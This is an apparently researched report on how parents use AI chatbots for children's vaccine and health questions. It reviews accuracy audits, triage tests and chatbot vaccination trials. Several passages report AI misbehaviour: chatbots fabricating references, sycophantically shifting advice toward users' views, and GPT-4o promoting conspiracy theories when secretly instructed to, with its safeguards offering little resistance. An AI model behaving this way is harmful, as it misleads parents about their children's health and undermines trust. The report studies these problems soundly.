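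Another father asked ChatGPT and recalled the answer as roughly that medical necessity decides the matter when there is no alternative. Islamic councils have reasoned similarly. The European Council for Fatwa and Research ruled in 2003 that polio vaccines with traces of a pig enzyme were acceptable because withholding them would do more harm. None of the 13 parents described consulting such a formal ruling, so the chatbot may have given this father something close to the expert answer that he hadn't found elsewhere.

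Friends and relatives also strongly influenced parents' decisions. One father chose a clinic because friends in the Turkish community had told him it avoided pork. His father, a doctor, told him that the required vaccines were important but that he should "absolutely" not get any extra ones. Even a parent who searched carefully and found accurate pages about an optional vaccine could turn it down on a relative's advice.

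Religious advice that parents trust can affect many children. Çelik and colleagues cite an estimate that 10 million Indonesian children missed a measles and rubella vaccination campaign after a provincial Islamic council questioned in 2018 whether the vaccine was halal. The national council had permitted the vaccine. Some of the children would probably have missed the campaign anyway.

The interviews show that the connection between a parent's beliefs and a child's vaccination record can be weak, but they can't show how common any of this is. Eleven of the 13 parents were fathers, nearly all had university degrees, and the researchers found them through a chain of acquaintances that began with one person in Connecticut.

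One of the fathers thought the MMR vaccine was unsafe and had used a religious exemption to refuse it for two of his children, although his reason was not religious. The family then moved to Connecticut, which stopped accepting religious exemptions in the 2022–23 school year, and the school warned him that his children needed the vaccine. He had them vaccinated but still thought the vaccine was unsafe. Laws don't always have this effect. In Italy, uptake of the polio and hepatitis B vaccines fell even though they were compulsory. A school in Connecticut, however, can refuse to admit an unvaccinated child.

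## How accurate are chatbots on child health and vaccines?

A parent who pastes an alarming phrase into Google may get a page of sites that repeat it. A chatbot writes its own reply, so it could correct the phrase instead. Researchers have audited chatbots' replies, using doctors or sometimes another language model to grade them. The test questions usually include facts that real users often leave out, so the audits mostly show how well chatbots answer clear questions.

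### Vaccine myths

In 2023 Deiana and colleagues asked ChatGPT about vaccine myths that the World Health Organization had rebutted. Washington and Yilma report in *AI Chatbots as Health Information Sources* that ChatGPT's overall accuracy in that study was 85.4%, and that GPT-4, the paid version at the time, gave clearer and more accurate answers than the free GPT-3.5. Both versions sometimes gave misleading information.

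Washington and Yilma also describe an informal test at KFF, where they worked. Yilma took 11 false claims from a KFF poll and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot whether each was true, first in November 2023 and again in March and August 2024. The chatbots rejected most of the claims. ChatGPT hedged the most at first, replying that there was still some debate about ivermectin, a drug for parasites, as a treatment for COVID-19. In 2024 it called more of the claims false and still hedged on only two, both about firearms.

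When Yilma asked whether COVID-19 vaccines had killed thousands of healthy people, ChatGPT replied that the benefits far outweighed the risks, without naming a trial that a doubtful reader could look up. Gemini named studies but sometimes got their details wrong. Washington and Yilma acknowledge that one person asking 11 questions can't establish an error rate.

Matthew Koh and colleagues in Singapore asked ChatGPT 15 common questions about vaccines, including some about side effects and cultural concerns. Two infectious disease specialists found the replies generally factual and reassuring, according to Finnegan (2025) in *Vaccine information*.

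These results are encouraging, but the questions were fairly easy. Health agencies have answered the common myths many times, so the models' training data probably included plenty of correct answers. It is harder to say whether a child who reacted badly to one dose should have the next, because the answer depends on the child.

### Why half of the answers looked problematic

In April 2026 Nicholas Tiller and colleagues published a much worse result in BMJ Open. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each, ten on each of five subjects that attract misinformation: vaccines, cancer, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that 30% of the 250 answers were somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic.

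The researchers called an answer problematic if a lay reader who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly end up with an ineffective treatment or be harmed. Two experts in each subject graded the answers on accuracy, completeness, and whether the chatbot gave unscientific claims the same weight as scientific ones.

The chatbots performed best on vaccines. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* gives mean scores of −2.57 for vaccines and +4.35 for nutrition, on a scale where zero is the result expected by chance and lower is better. The scores rank the subjects but don't show what share of the vaccine answers were problematic, though it was presumably well under half.

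The researchers also designed their questions to push chatbots towards bad advice, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, far more than closed questions, which often had a single right answer. Open-ended questions usually asked for a list, which gives a chatbot more chances to include something dubious.

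According to ScienceAlert, 58% of Grok's answers were problematic, compared with 52% of ChatGPT's and 50% of Meta AI's. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) reports that the differences in quality between the five chatbots were not statistically significant. The chatbots answered confidently, gave few caveats, and refused only two questions, neither about vaccines.

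The team ran the audit in February 2025, and the companies have since replaced the models behind these chatbots, so the results describe what parents could have read almost two years ago. None of the five chatbots gave a fully accurate list of references, and *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, a study of answers about a skin condition, found the same problem in newer models. ChatGPT-5.2 fabricated between 18% and 50% of its references, and DeepSeek-V3.2 fabricated between 10% and 58%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. A parent who looks up a study that a chatbot cites may find that it doesn't exist.

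### Chatbots compared with search engines

Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2024), in *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions*, put 150 yes-or-no questions to both kinds of tool. A typical question of this type is whether dexamethasone, a steroid, is a good treatment for croup, a childhood infection that causes a barking cough. The correct answer is yes. The questions came from a public collection that also records the answer supported by medical consensus.

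Between 50% and 70% of the results from Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo gave the right answer. Seven language models, including GPT-4 (then the model behind ChatGPT) and Meta's Llama 3, answered correctly about 80% of the time.

The search engines scored lower mostly because many pages never gave a clear yes or no, a problem that the British audit of children's health advice had already found in 2010. Of the pages that did answer, 80% to 90% were right. The researchers simulated two kinds of user. The first accepted the first clear answer, after reading about two results. The second read about five results to collect three answers and went with the majority. The second user did no better than the first, and both did worse than the language models.

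All the models failed on some of the same questions, and the researchers read the explanations to see why. Most of the errors contradicted medical consensus. For example, GPT-4 replied that some research suggested evening primrose oil may help with eczema, which the evidence doesn't support. In other cases the models misread the question. Asked whether bleach can prevent COVID-19, models warned against swallowing it, although the question was about cleaning surfaces. A few answers were too vague to count as yes or no. Search engines also did worse on these questions than on the rest, with 4% to 23% of their top ten results correct, so the difficulty seems to lie more in the topics than in the tool.

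Small changes to the instructions also affected accuracy. On the 50 newest questions, ChatGPT answered 76% correctly when given only the question and 90% when the instructions steered it towards expert sources. Parents seldom write such instructions. GPT-4's accuracy varied less on those questions, but it scored only 68% on an older set even with the expert instructions.

Giving the models three passages from Google's top results sometimes helped. The models rarely failed when all three passages were right, but their accuracy fell sharply when all three were wrong. The accuracy of a chatbot that uses retrieval therefore depends heavily on the pages it fetches.

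### How urgent is it?

A worried parent also needs sound advice on how urgently to seek care. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on 30 medical scenarios, each written once with test results and once without. They varied details such as the patient's race and sex to make 960 messages, and ran them from 9 to 11 January on a system built on GPT-5 mini. For each message, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency room now).

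ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, a figure widely repeated in the news and based on two conditions. It rated a worsening asthma attack too low in 28 of 32 answers, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of someone short of insulin, too low in 5 of 32. In a separate set of more obvious emergencies (stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a torn aorta), it made no such errors in 128 answers.

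In the asthma case, the chatbot often treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. It made the opposite mistake with mild problems that doctors thought a person could watch at home. For these, 65% of its answers were too urgent, and the figure was 95% when the message contained no test results. Parents rarely have test results to type in, so this could lead to many unnecessary appointments.

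Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, reran the same 60 cases on six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used one version of each case and changed only the wording of the message and the form of the answer. The share of emergencies that the models rated too low changed a great deal:

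| Message | Answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt | One letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Patient-style rewrite | One letter only | 21% |
| Original wording without the answer rules | Free text | 35% |
| Patient-style rewrite | Free text | 50% |

For the patient-style messages, every free-text answer counted as a miss advised seeing a doctor within a day or two. A typical reply on ketoacidosis told the person to check their blood sugar and ketones now, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. Two language models grading the answers had to reduce this to a single letter, and usually chose C. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free-text answers depended on something the patient still had to find out or report, and 37% asked the patient a question. The original test had told the chatbot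 to choose a letter even if it would normally ask for more information.

A doctor who read a sample of the free-text answers rated 20 of 23 as safe, and did not agree that the asthma case had to go to an emergency department. Fraile Navarro and colleagues are right that the 52% is not a general error rate for chatbots. But they did not test ChatGPT Health, and the difference between "today" and "now" can matter, because a parent who reads "get seen today" at ten at night may wait for the doctor's surgery to open.

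Free-text answers to patient-style messages were also less accurate when the case described only symptoms (73%) than when it included measurements (85%), and parents usually have only symptoms to go on. The ketoacidosis case without measurements was unusual, since someone who knows they have diabetes would normally have a glucose meter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that the realistic case is someone with undiagnosed diabetes. That could well be a thirsty, tired child, but none of their messages described such a child.

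The messages in Ramaswamy and colleagues' test all came from adults describing themselves. Fraile Navarro's team had a doctor check its rewritten messages and replaced one because the rewrite had made a relative the speaker. Neither test therefore shows how well a chatbot handles questions asked on someone else's behalf, such as a parent's question about a child.

A chatbot's stated confidence is little help in spotting these errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers gave 112 written psychiatric cases to 15 chatbots and asked for a confidence rating with each answer. About 96% of the ratings were high, including those for all 23 answers that underestimated an emergency.

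### What counts as severe harm

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) that measures potential harm instead of accuracy. Its 100 cases cover ten specialties and are based on real messages in which primary care doctors at Stanford asked specialists for advice, rewritten to protect patients' privacy. Each case has a list of things a doctor might do, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular antibiotic.

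Three doctors rated every action on the list from 1 to 9. A 9 meant that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a 1 meant that doing it could. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors gave the action that extreme rating. Otherwise, the researchers moved it down a level. This strict definition makes the results more convincing than if one doctor could label an error severe.

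In the latest results, mainly from tests in May and June 2026, 20 language models and four AI tools built for clinicians made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical tools, which search medical literature before answering, did best. Wu and colleagues calculated that a doctor doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the systems.

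More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The grader, another language model, often counted an action as missing if the reply implied it without stating it. Many of the missing items were about counselling or follow-up, and a doctor would probably supply some of these without being reminded. Such omissions could matter more to a parent, who may not know, for example, that a child on a new medicine needs a blood test in two weeks.

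The ten specialties do not include paediatrics, and doctors wrote the original questions, so the percentages don't measure how often a chatbot gives parents dangerous advice about a child.

### Tests with questions about children

Studies that do ask about children tend to be smaller, and they mostly grade the general quality of an answer.

*The readability and quality paradox*, a September 2026 study of questions about chest pain in children, describes two earlier studies. In the first, researchers asked four chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V2) 28 questions in the style of a parent or carer. They judged the answers moderately useful, but all four chatbots wrote above the recommended reading level. In the second, ChatGPT-4 left out important information about Kawasaki disease. An accurate answer could still harm a child if it left out how urgent treatment is.

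Chatbots scored higher in *Comprehensive evaluation of large language models for pediatric pectus excavatum education*, published in October 2026, in which surgeons graded answers in Chinese to 30 common questions about a sunken breastbone in children. ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi all averaged above 4.9 out of 6 for accuracy, completeness and relevance. Claude scored highest for accuracy, at 5.39. However, a chatbot could average this high and still give one dangerous answer among the 30, and parents rarely have to make urgent decisions about a sunken breastbone.

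In *Evaluating large language models in pediatric fever management* (2025), doctors and relatives of child patients rated chatbots' answers about fever. Doctors gave higher marks for accuracy than for other qualities. For example, they rated Perplexity's answers lower for completeness and practicality than for correctness. The relatives' ratings did not differ significantly between qualities. One explanation is that parents can't easily tell what an answer has left out.

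These studies also lag behind the chatbots available to parents. *Evaluation of generative AI-driven chatbots as sources of consumer health information* (Gong, Na and colleagues, August 2026) tested chatbots on hand, foot and mouth disease, a common infection in small children. The chatbots included ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were already old by the time the study was published. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* (November 2026) tested newer chatbots, but on questions about a wrist injury. Graders found an inaccurate or misleading statement in 8 of 44 answers, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found none in the answers from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity, and judged no answer potentially harmful. Newer models do seem to make fewer errors, though 11 questions per chatbot are too few to be sure.

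### Why the scores conflict

Chatbots fail 3% to 52% of the time, depending on the test. Much of the spread comes from what researchers asked and what they counted as a failure.

| Test | When run | What the chatbot had to do | What counted as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernández-Pichel and colleagues | 2024 or earlier | Answer yes or no | An answer that did not match medical consensus | About 20% |
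| Tiller and colleagues | February 2025 | Answer questions designed to invite misinformation | Advice that could lead to ineffective treatment or harm | 50% |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | January 2026 | Choose one of four levels of urgency | Rating an emergency too low | 52% |
| Wu and colleagues | Mainly May and June 2026 | Write a plan for a doctor's patient | An error that three doctors all rated severe | 3% to 25% of cases |

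Multiple-choice questions don't show whether a chatbot would leave out a warning sign, because it answers with a single letter. The format can also cause errors. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro their own asthma case 25 times as a multiple-choice question, and it never chose the emergency department. When it answered the same case in its own words, it recommended emergency care all 25 times. The Claude models answered correctly in both formats.

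Results for ordinary patients' questions seem to fall in the middle. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2* cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which the share of problematic answers ranged from 22% for Claude to 43% for Meta's Llama, and the share of unsafe answers from 5% for Claude to 13% for Llama and GPT-4o. Newer models have replaced all of these.

### When the question already contains an answer

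Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. *Potential Use of AI Chatbots by Patients With Bowel Tumors* explains that this tendency probably comes from training that rewards replies people like. A chatbot may confirm a false belief or take back a correct statement when the user objects.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested something close to this by adding to half of their messages a remark that played down the symptoms, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). In borderline cases, where doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency, 13% of answers shifted towards less urgent care with the remark, compared with 3% without it. Nearly all answers stayed within the range doctors had accepted. The remark made no significant difference in clear-cut cases.

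A parent who adds that Grandma thinks it's just a cold could have the same effect on a borderline case. Some newer models are also affected by such remarks. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran all 16 versions of the asthma and ketoacidosis cases without measurements, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 7 of 16 asthma versions and 9 of 16 ketoacidosis versions, and its answers varied most when the remark was present.

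A person's wishes can have a similar influence. In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, a cancer patient had reacted severely to an infusion but wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, suggested trying again cautiously because of the patient's wishes and the lack of alternatives, and it received a lower score for this advice.

There is less evidence about vaccines. A good test would ask a chatbot the same question neutrally and in a hesitant parent's words, as Hu and colleagues did with AI Overviews on pregnancy and baby care, but the vaccine tests did not do this. Tiller's team asked questions that leaned towards misinformation, and the vaccine answers were still the best of the five subjects, which suggests that chatbots handle such questions fairly well.

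Hesitant parents ask whether vaccines cause autism, a question with a settled answer that GPT-4 gave clearly when Fernández-Pichel's team asked. They may also ask whether they can reasonably wait until the child is two, or how to space out the injections. These questions assume that delay is an option, and a chatbot can be helpful and polite by planning the delay without mentioning that the child would be unprotected for months.

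## Can a chatbot help parents decide to vaccinate?

A general chatbot has no instructions to argue for the standard schedule when a parent asks how to space out a baby's injections. But researchers have also set up chatbots to argue for vaccination and tested them on parents in randomised trials. Most of these trials concern the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes almost all cervical cancer. The World Health Organization recommends the vaccine for girls aged 9 to 14, before they become sexually active, so parents have to decide long before cervical cancer could appear.

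### Two weeks with a chatbot in China

The best result so far comes from a trial in China, which Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*. In early 2024, they studied 2,671 parents at ten middle schools in Shanghai and Anhui province. The parents had daughters, mostly aged 12 to 15, who had neither had the HPV vaccine nor booked it. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes, so parents in the same class group chat were always assigned together. Ninety classes got the chatbot and 90 got usual care, meaning whatever HPV promotion the local health services already ran.

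Families had to pay for the vaccine themselves. A dose of the Chinese-made version cost $48. Most parents preferred an imported one that protects against nine types of the virus, but it cost $183 a dose and usually required a wait of six months or more. Fewer than 5% of Chinese girls aged 9 to 14 had been vaccinated by 2022.

The chatbot ran on GPT-4 and retrieved information from a database of material only from Chinese health authorities. The database covered safety, prices, common rumours, and where and how to book. Parents could choose an "expert" mode, with detailed answers and references, or a warmer and simpler "nurse" mode. Coordinators sent them the link every four days for two weeks.

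| Outcome after two weeks | Chatbot | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter vaccinated or booked | 7.1% (92 of 1,294) | 1.8% (25 of 1,377) |
| Daughter vaccinated | 1.3% (17) | 0.1% (1) |
| Parent consulted a health professional about the vaccine | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Parent willing to vaccinate | 70.9% (74.3% before) | 68.1% (72.1% before) |
| Parent highly confident in the vaccine | 66.5% (61.4% before) | 60.3% (57.8% before) |
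| Average knowledge score out of 10 | 7.1 (6.3 before) | 6.2 (6.1 before) |

The chatbot significantly increased vaccinations and bookings, consultations and knowledge. It made no significant difference to willingness or confidence.

### One extra booking for every 19 parents

After adjusting for differences between the groups, Hou and colleagues calculated that parents offered the chatbot were 3.85 times as likely to vaccinate or book. That ratio is large partly because only 1.8% of parents in the other group did either. The difference in percentage points gives a better idea of the benefit. Among parents offered the chatbot, 7.1% vaccinated or booked, which is 5.3 points higher. That amounts to one more girl vaccinated or booked for about every 19 parents offered the chatbot.

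Most of the 92 were bookings. Counting only girls who had received a dose, the share was 1.31%, against 0.07% in the comparison group. That gap of 1.24 points is about one extra vaccination for every 81 parents, but the estimate is shaky because only one girl in the comparison group had been vaccinated.

If every booking had led to a dose, the long-run figure would be close to 19. But the researchers checked doses against official records and relied on parents' own reports for bookings, and the results don't show how many of the 75 bookings in the chatbot group parents kept. The gap could also have narrowed later if the chatbot mostly prompted earlier bookings from parents who would have booked that year anyway.

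About 19% of the parents in each group dropped out before the final survey, and the percentages exclude them. If none of those parents had booked, the shares would be 5.7% and 1.5%, and the number of parents per additional booking would rise from 19 to about 23, so the dropouts probably don't change the result much.

The effect on consultations was much larger. For about every three parents offered the chatbot, one more reported consulting a professional, which runs against the worry that chatbots replace doctors.

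### Acting without a change of mind

Oddly, more parents acted even though no more of them were willing. The question about willingness was imprecise, since it counted "willing" and "strongly willing" together. But about three-quarters of the parents were already willing when the trial began, and hardly any girls in China had had the vaccine. The chatbot probably helped mainly by telling willing parents where to go, what it would cost and how to book, rather than by changing minds.

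Parents in the chatbot group got a message about the HPV vaccine every four days and the others did not. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore have come from the reminders, and the trial can't separate their effect from the chatbot's. Hou and colleagues acknowledge this. They also point out that the opening survey may have prompted some parents in the comparison group to act, which would make the chatbot look less effective than it was.

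Parents' trust in whoever offers the chatbot may also matter. Leesa Lin, one of the researchers, told the German broadcaster DW that parents found it trustworthy particularly when credible health institutions introduced it. In this trial, class teachers had recruited the parents.

Of the parents who used the chatbot, 89% asked about safety or side effects, and these questions made up almost a quarter of the 16,950 they asked. Among parents who used it more than twice, 9.2% vaccinated or booked, compared with 4.5% of those who used it once or twice. The figures were 9.6% for parents who tried the nurse mode and 5.2% for those who used only the expert mode, which the researchers take as a sign that simpler, friendlier language works better. However, parents chose the mode and how often to return, and some may have already decided to book and come back to ask about appointments.

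### Three minutes with a chatbot or a leaflet

Health agencies already have leaflets and web pages to persuade parents, so they need to know whether a chatbot does better. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, published in JAMA Network Open in June 2026. Each parent had a child aged 11 to 17 who, as far as they knew, had not had the HPV vaccine. The parents were generally reluctant, rating their likelihood of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100 on average.

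About a week after that first survey, one group of parents saw no message, and a second spent at least three minutes reading their own government's material on the vaccine (589 to 680 words). The other two groups chatted for at least three minutes with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to encourage vaccination and had given the parent's main reason for not vaccinating. For one of these groups, it answered in its default style, often with paragraphs and bullet points. For the other, a "conversational" version kept to three sentences per message.

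Sehgal and colleagues report the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Compared with no message, d was 0.53 for the government material, 0.48 for the default chatbot and 0.33 for the conversational chatbot.

These values depend on which standard deviation goes into the sum. The researchers used the variation left over after accounting for each parent's first answer, which was about 25 points. The government material raised intention by 13.5 points, and 13.5 divided by 25 is roughly 0.53. The parents' original answers varied more, with a standard deviation of 34 points, and dividing by that would give about 0.4. The gains in points are easier to compare over time:

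| Gain over no message (0–100 scale) | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government material | 13.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Default chatbot | 12.1 | 3.3 (not significant) | 3.7 (not significant) |
| Conversational chatbot | 8.4 | 3.8 | 3.0 (not significant) |

Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the study's senior author, said in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026) that the effect of reading a government web page "actually lasted longer". The trial provides good evidence that the chatbots did no better than the government material, but much weaker evidence that their effect faded faster. The default chatbot's gain at 45 days narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053), and the 2.2-point gap between the chatbot and the government material could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28).

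### Why the chatbot did no better than the leaflet

In the chats, parents typed an average of 63 words while the default chatbot wrote 821, so parents spent most of the time reading a text slightly longer than the leaflet. The conversational chatbot wrote 373 words and had the smallest effect. The trial didn't vary length on its own, but the pattern suggests that the amount of information mattered more than the back-and-forth.

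Warmth didn't seem to help either. Parents rated the default chatbot as more empathetic than the leaflet, but it persuaded them no better. In an exploratory analysis, chats that relied on trusted experts or evidence were associated with higher intentions to vaccinate afterwards, and chats that relied on personal empathy with lower intentions. But a chatbot may respond with more sympathy to a parent who is resisting, so this doesn't mean that empathy makes parents less willing to vaccinate.

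The trial may have made the chatbots look more effective than they are, because more parents dropped out of the chatbot groups. Among parents who had started the main survey, 39 in the default chatbot group and 33 in the conversational chatbot group left before giving their final rating, compared with 9 in the leaflet group and 11 in the group with no message. Parents who gave no rating were slightly more hesitant about vaccines in general. The researchers estimated the missing answers statistically, which works only if the parents who left resembled those who stayed in relevant ways.

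The leaflet might also be less effective in real life. The researchers kept it on the screen for three minutes, and Neil Sehgal, the first author, wonders whether hesitant parents would choose to read a government page for that long. When given the choice, parents stayed about 70 seconds longer with the default chatbot.

### Did the children get vaccinated?

None of the messages significantly increased the share of parents who reported that their child had been vaccinated by day 45. Compared with the group that received no message, the odds of reporting a vaccination were 1.7 times as high with the default chatbot (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.3) and 1.6 times as high with the government material (0.8 to 3.0). These results are compatible with both no effect and a large one.

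The trial was too small to tell the two apart. The researchers had planned for 431 parents in each group and got about 324, and only 82 parents in the trial reported a vaccination by day 45. The children also needed an appointment, and 45 days may not have been long enough for some families to get one. Sehgal and colleagues still consider the lack of a clear effect on vaccination more important than the gains in intention. Hardly any of the American parents clicked a link to book a vaccine appointment, and nobody in the leaflet group did.

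### Other trials with hesitant parents

A much larger trial had a similar result. *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent* covers 7,368 Americans, recruited in October 2025, who either had an unvaccinated child or had no children yet. They chatted with GPT-4 Turbo about the HPV vaccine, read a CDC brochure, or chatted with the AI about something unrelated. Compared with the unrelated chat, the vaccine chat raised intentions to vaccinate by 9.7 points out of 100 for sons and 7.7 for daughters, while the brochure raised them by 8.0 and 5.5. The differences of about two points between the vaccine chat and the brochure were not statistically significant.

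Parents may differ in how they respond to the chat, which an average wouldn't show. The chat was significantly more likely than the brochure to produce an increase of more than 30 points, so it may suit a minority of parents with a specific worry that a brochure doesn't answer. But the researchers looked for this only after seeing the data, so another trial needs to confirm it. A separate AI model checked the 15,559 claims GPT-4 Turbo made and rated 0.4% of them, or about 60, as medically inaccurate.

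Sehgal and colleagues describe an American trial in which a GPT-4 chatbot beat a CDC brochure. But parents spent much longer with the chatbot, and the researchers measured intentions only in the same sitting.

The MMR vaccine is more urgent than the HPV vaccine because it protects young children against measles, which is spreading again in the United States. *Informational briefing followed by LLM-guided motivational interview increases MMR vaccination intent* reports a small trial with 180 American parents who were hesitant about MMR. Half read a short briefing on the vaccine and then had a motivational interview with an AI, a style of counselling that draws out people's own concerns and reasons instead of lecturing them. The other half read and chatted about car seat safety. The vaccine group's intention to vaccinate ended about one point higher on a scale from 1 to 7. The difference was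 about the same in a separate sample of 66 parents whom the researchers contacted again later.

That is a sizeable gain, but nobody got the briefing alone, so the trial can't show whether the AI interview added anything to it. The trial also didn't measure vaccination.

In France, researchers tested a COVID-19 vaccine chatbot that gave prewritten answers to questions people chose from a list. According to The Communication Initiative, people were more willing to be vaccinated right after using it, but a later survey found no significant difference from the control group.

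Teenagers could have a say in the decision too, but the Chinese researchers note that they didn't speak to the daughters. *Designing for Adolescent Voice in Health Decisions* (2026) describes an animated agent that talks to parents and adolescents about the HPV vaccine. The paper reports on only 21 of a planned 875 pairs, with four in the control group, so the trial can't show whether including the child helps.

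University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Will Use AI to Help Boost HPV Vaccine Confidence* announces two more trials, an online one comparing an HPV chatbot with a CDC pamphlet and another in Baltimore clinics, including paediatricians' offices. A planned trial led by Lin will compare a chatbot with a UNICEF infographic among 5,000 parents in five European countries, according to the registry entry on Syfrah (2026). Its main outcome is whether parents can tell true statements about vaccines from false ones, so it won't show whether more children get vaccinated.

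### Why the Chinese result was so different

The comparison group explains part of the difference. In the HPV and MMR trials, chatbots clearly did better than no message or an unrelated chat, but they did no better than good official material in the two trials where parents spent a few minutes on it. The Chinese parents in the usual-care group had access to local promotion, but nobody sent them anything to read. A leaflet sent every four days might have worked as well as the chatbot.

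The Chinese parents had access for two weeks, but the typical parent logged in once, and the typical session lasted 2.9 minutes, so total reading time was probably similar to that in the three-minute trial. However, the Chinese parents could open the chatbot when a question occurred to them, and they got several nudges to do so.

Chinese parents had to pay $48 or more for each dose, which should have weakened the chatbot's effect. But cost and short supply also help explain why so many willing parents had not yet vaccinated their daughters. In Britain and Canada, public programmes offer teenagers the vaccine free, so parents whose child still hasn't had it are more likely to have decided against it. Persuading those who have decided against it is harder than helping willing parents to book. If this explanation is right, the Chinese chatbot's effect might not carry over to places with free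 vaccination in schools, as Hou and colleagues caution. The effect may not last in China either. The government announced in September 2025 that HPV vaccination would join the national immunisation programme, according to *Effectiveness of information interventions in reducing HPV vaccine hesitancy* (2026).

The trials also measured different outcomes. Hou and colleagues counted bookings, a firmer commitment than a rating out of 100 and much easier to obtain in two weeks than a vaccination. Sehgal and colleagues counted vaccinations that parents reported, a stricter test for a trial with so few vaccinated children. Intention is a poor guide to uptake, since the Chinese chatbot raised bookings without raising willingness, and the chatbots in the other trial raised intention without clearly raising vaccination.

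One trial among older adults supports the idea that repeated contact matters. *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults* followed 374 people aged 65 or over in Hong Kong, where they can get the pneumococcal vaccine for free. One group had four monthly sessions with a chatbot that tailored its messages and answered questions, and significantly more of them got vaccinated than in a group that received a standard online programme without live answers. However, the participants were deciding for themselves rather than for their children, and the trial did not test repetition separately from tailoring and live answers.

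The Penn team hopes to test chatbots that book appointments, send reminders and contact clinicians. That seems sensible, since the only trial that increased vaccination among parents' children provided booking information and reminders.

### If someone gave the chatbot different instructions

All the chatbots in these trials were designed to support vaccination. For good ethical reasons, none of the trials had a chatbot argue against it. The closest evidence on how such a chatbot might affect people comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that the researchers had secretly told to argue either for or against it.

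With the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief in the conspiracy theory rose by 11.9 points out of 100 when the AI argued for it and fell by a similar 12.9 points when the AI argued against it. OpenAI's safeguards did little to prevent the misleading arguments, and GPT-4o tried to persuade people of the theory in 97% of the conversations meant to promote it. In an otherwise similar experiment with a version stripped of its safeguards, people rated the AI's arguments as better and the AI as more collaborative when it was misleading them than when it argued against the theory.

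Nearly a quarter of the checkable claims that GPT-4o made when arguing for conspiracy theories were false. When the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, that share fell to 6%, and the rise in belief shrank by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points. The instruction hardly changed the AI's ability to talk people out of a theory. Newer models may be harder to misuse, since GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory. A second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting level.

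Hesitant parents are like people who are unsure about a conspiracy theory in that they have doubts but haven't made up their minds, although parents also have a child to protect and often a doctor to ask. Still, the results suggest that a chatbot told to discourage vaccination could probably weaken parents' intentions about as much as the trial chatbots strengthened them. It might not have to lie, since belief in the conspiracy theory still rose a little when the chatbot was told to be accurate, and a chatbot could describe a vaccine's real side effects at length while barely mentioning the disease.

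Even when a chatbot is instructed to be accurate, its accuracy also depends on its sources. The Chinese chatbot drew only on official sources, so it protected parents from rumours but would also have repeated any official mistakes. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026) put 37 questions about vaccines, autism and other subjects to the US government's chatbot, which answered some correctly and others incorrectly.

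## What happens when the official sources behind the answers change?

Google's ranking should favour official sites for health questions, and Google built AI Overviews on the assumption that high-ranking pages are accurate, according to *Google removes some AI health summaries after investigation finds “dangerous” flaws*.

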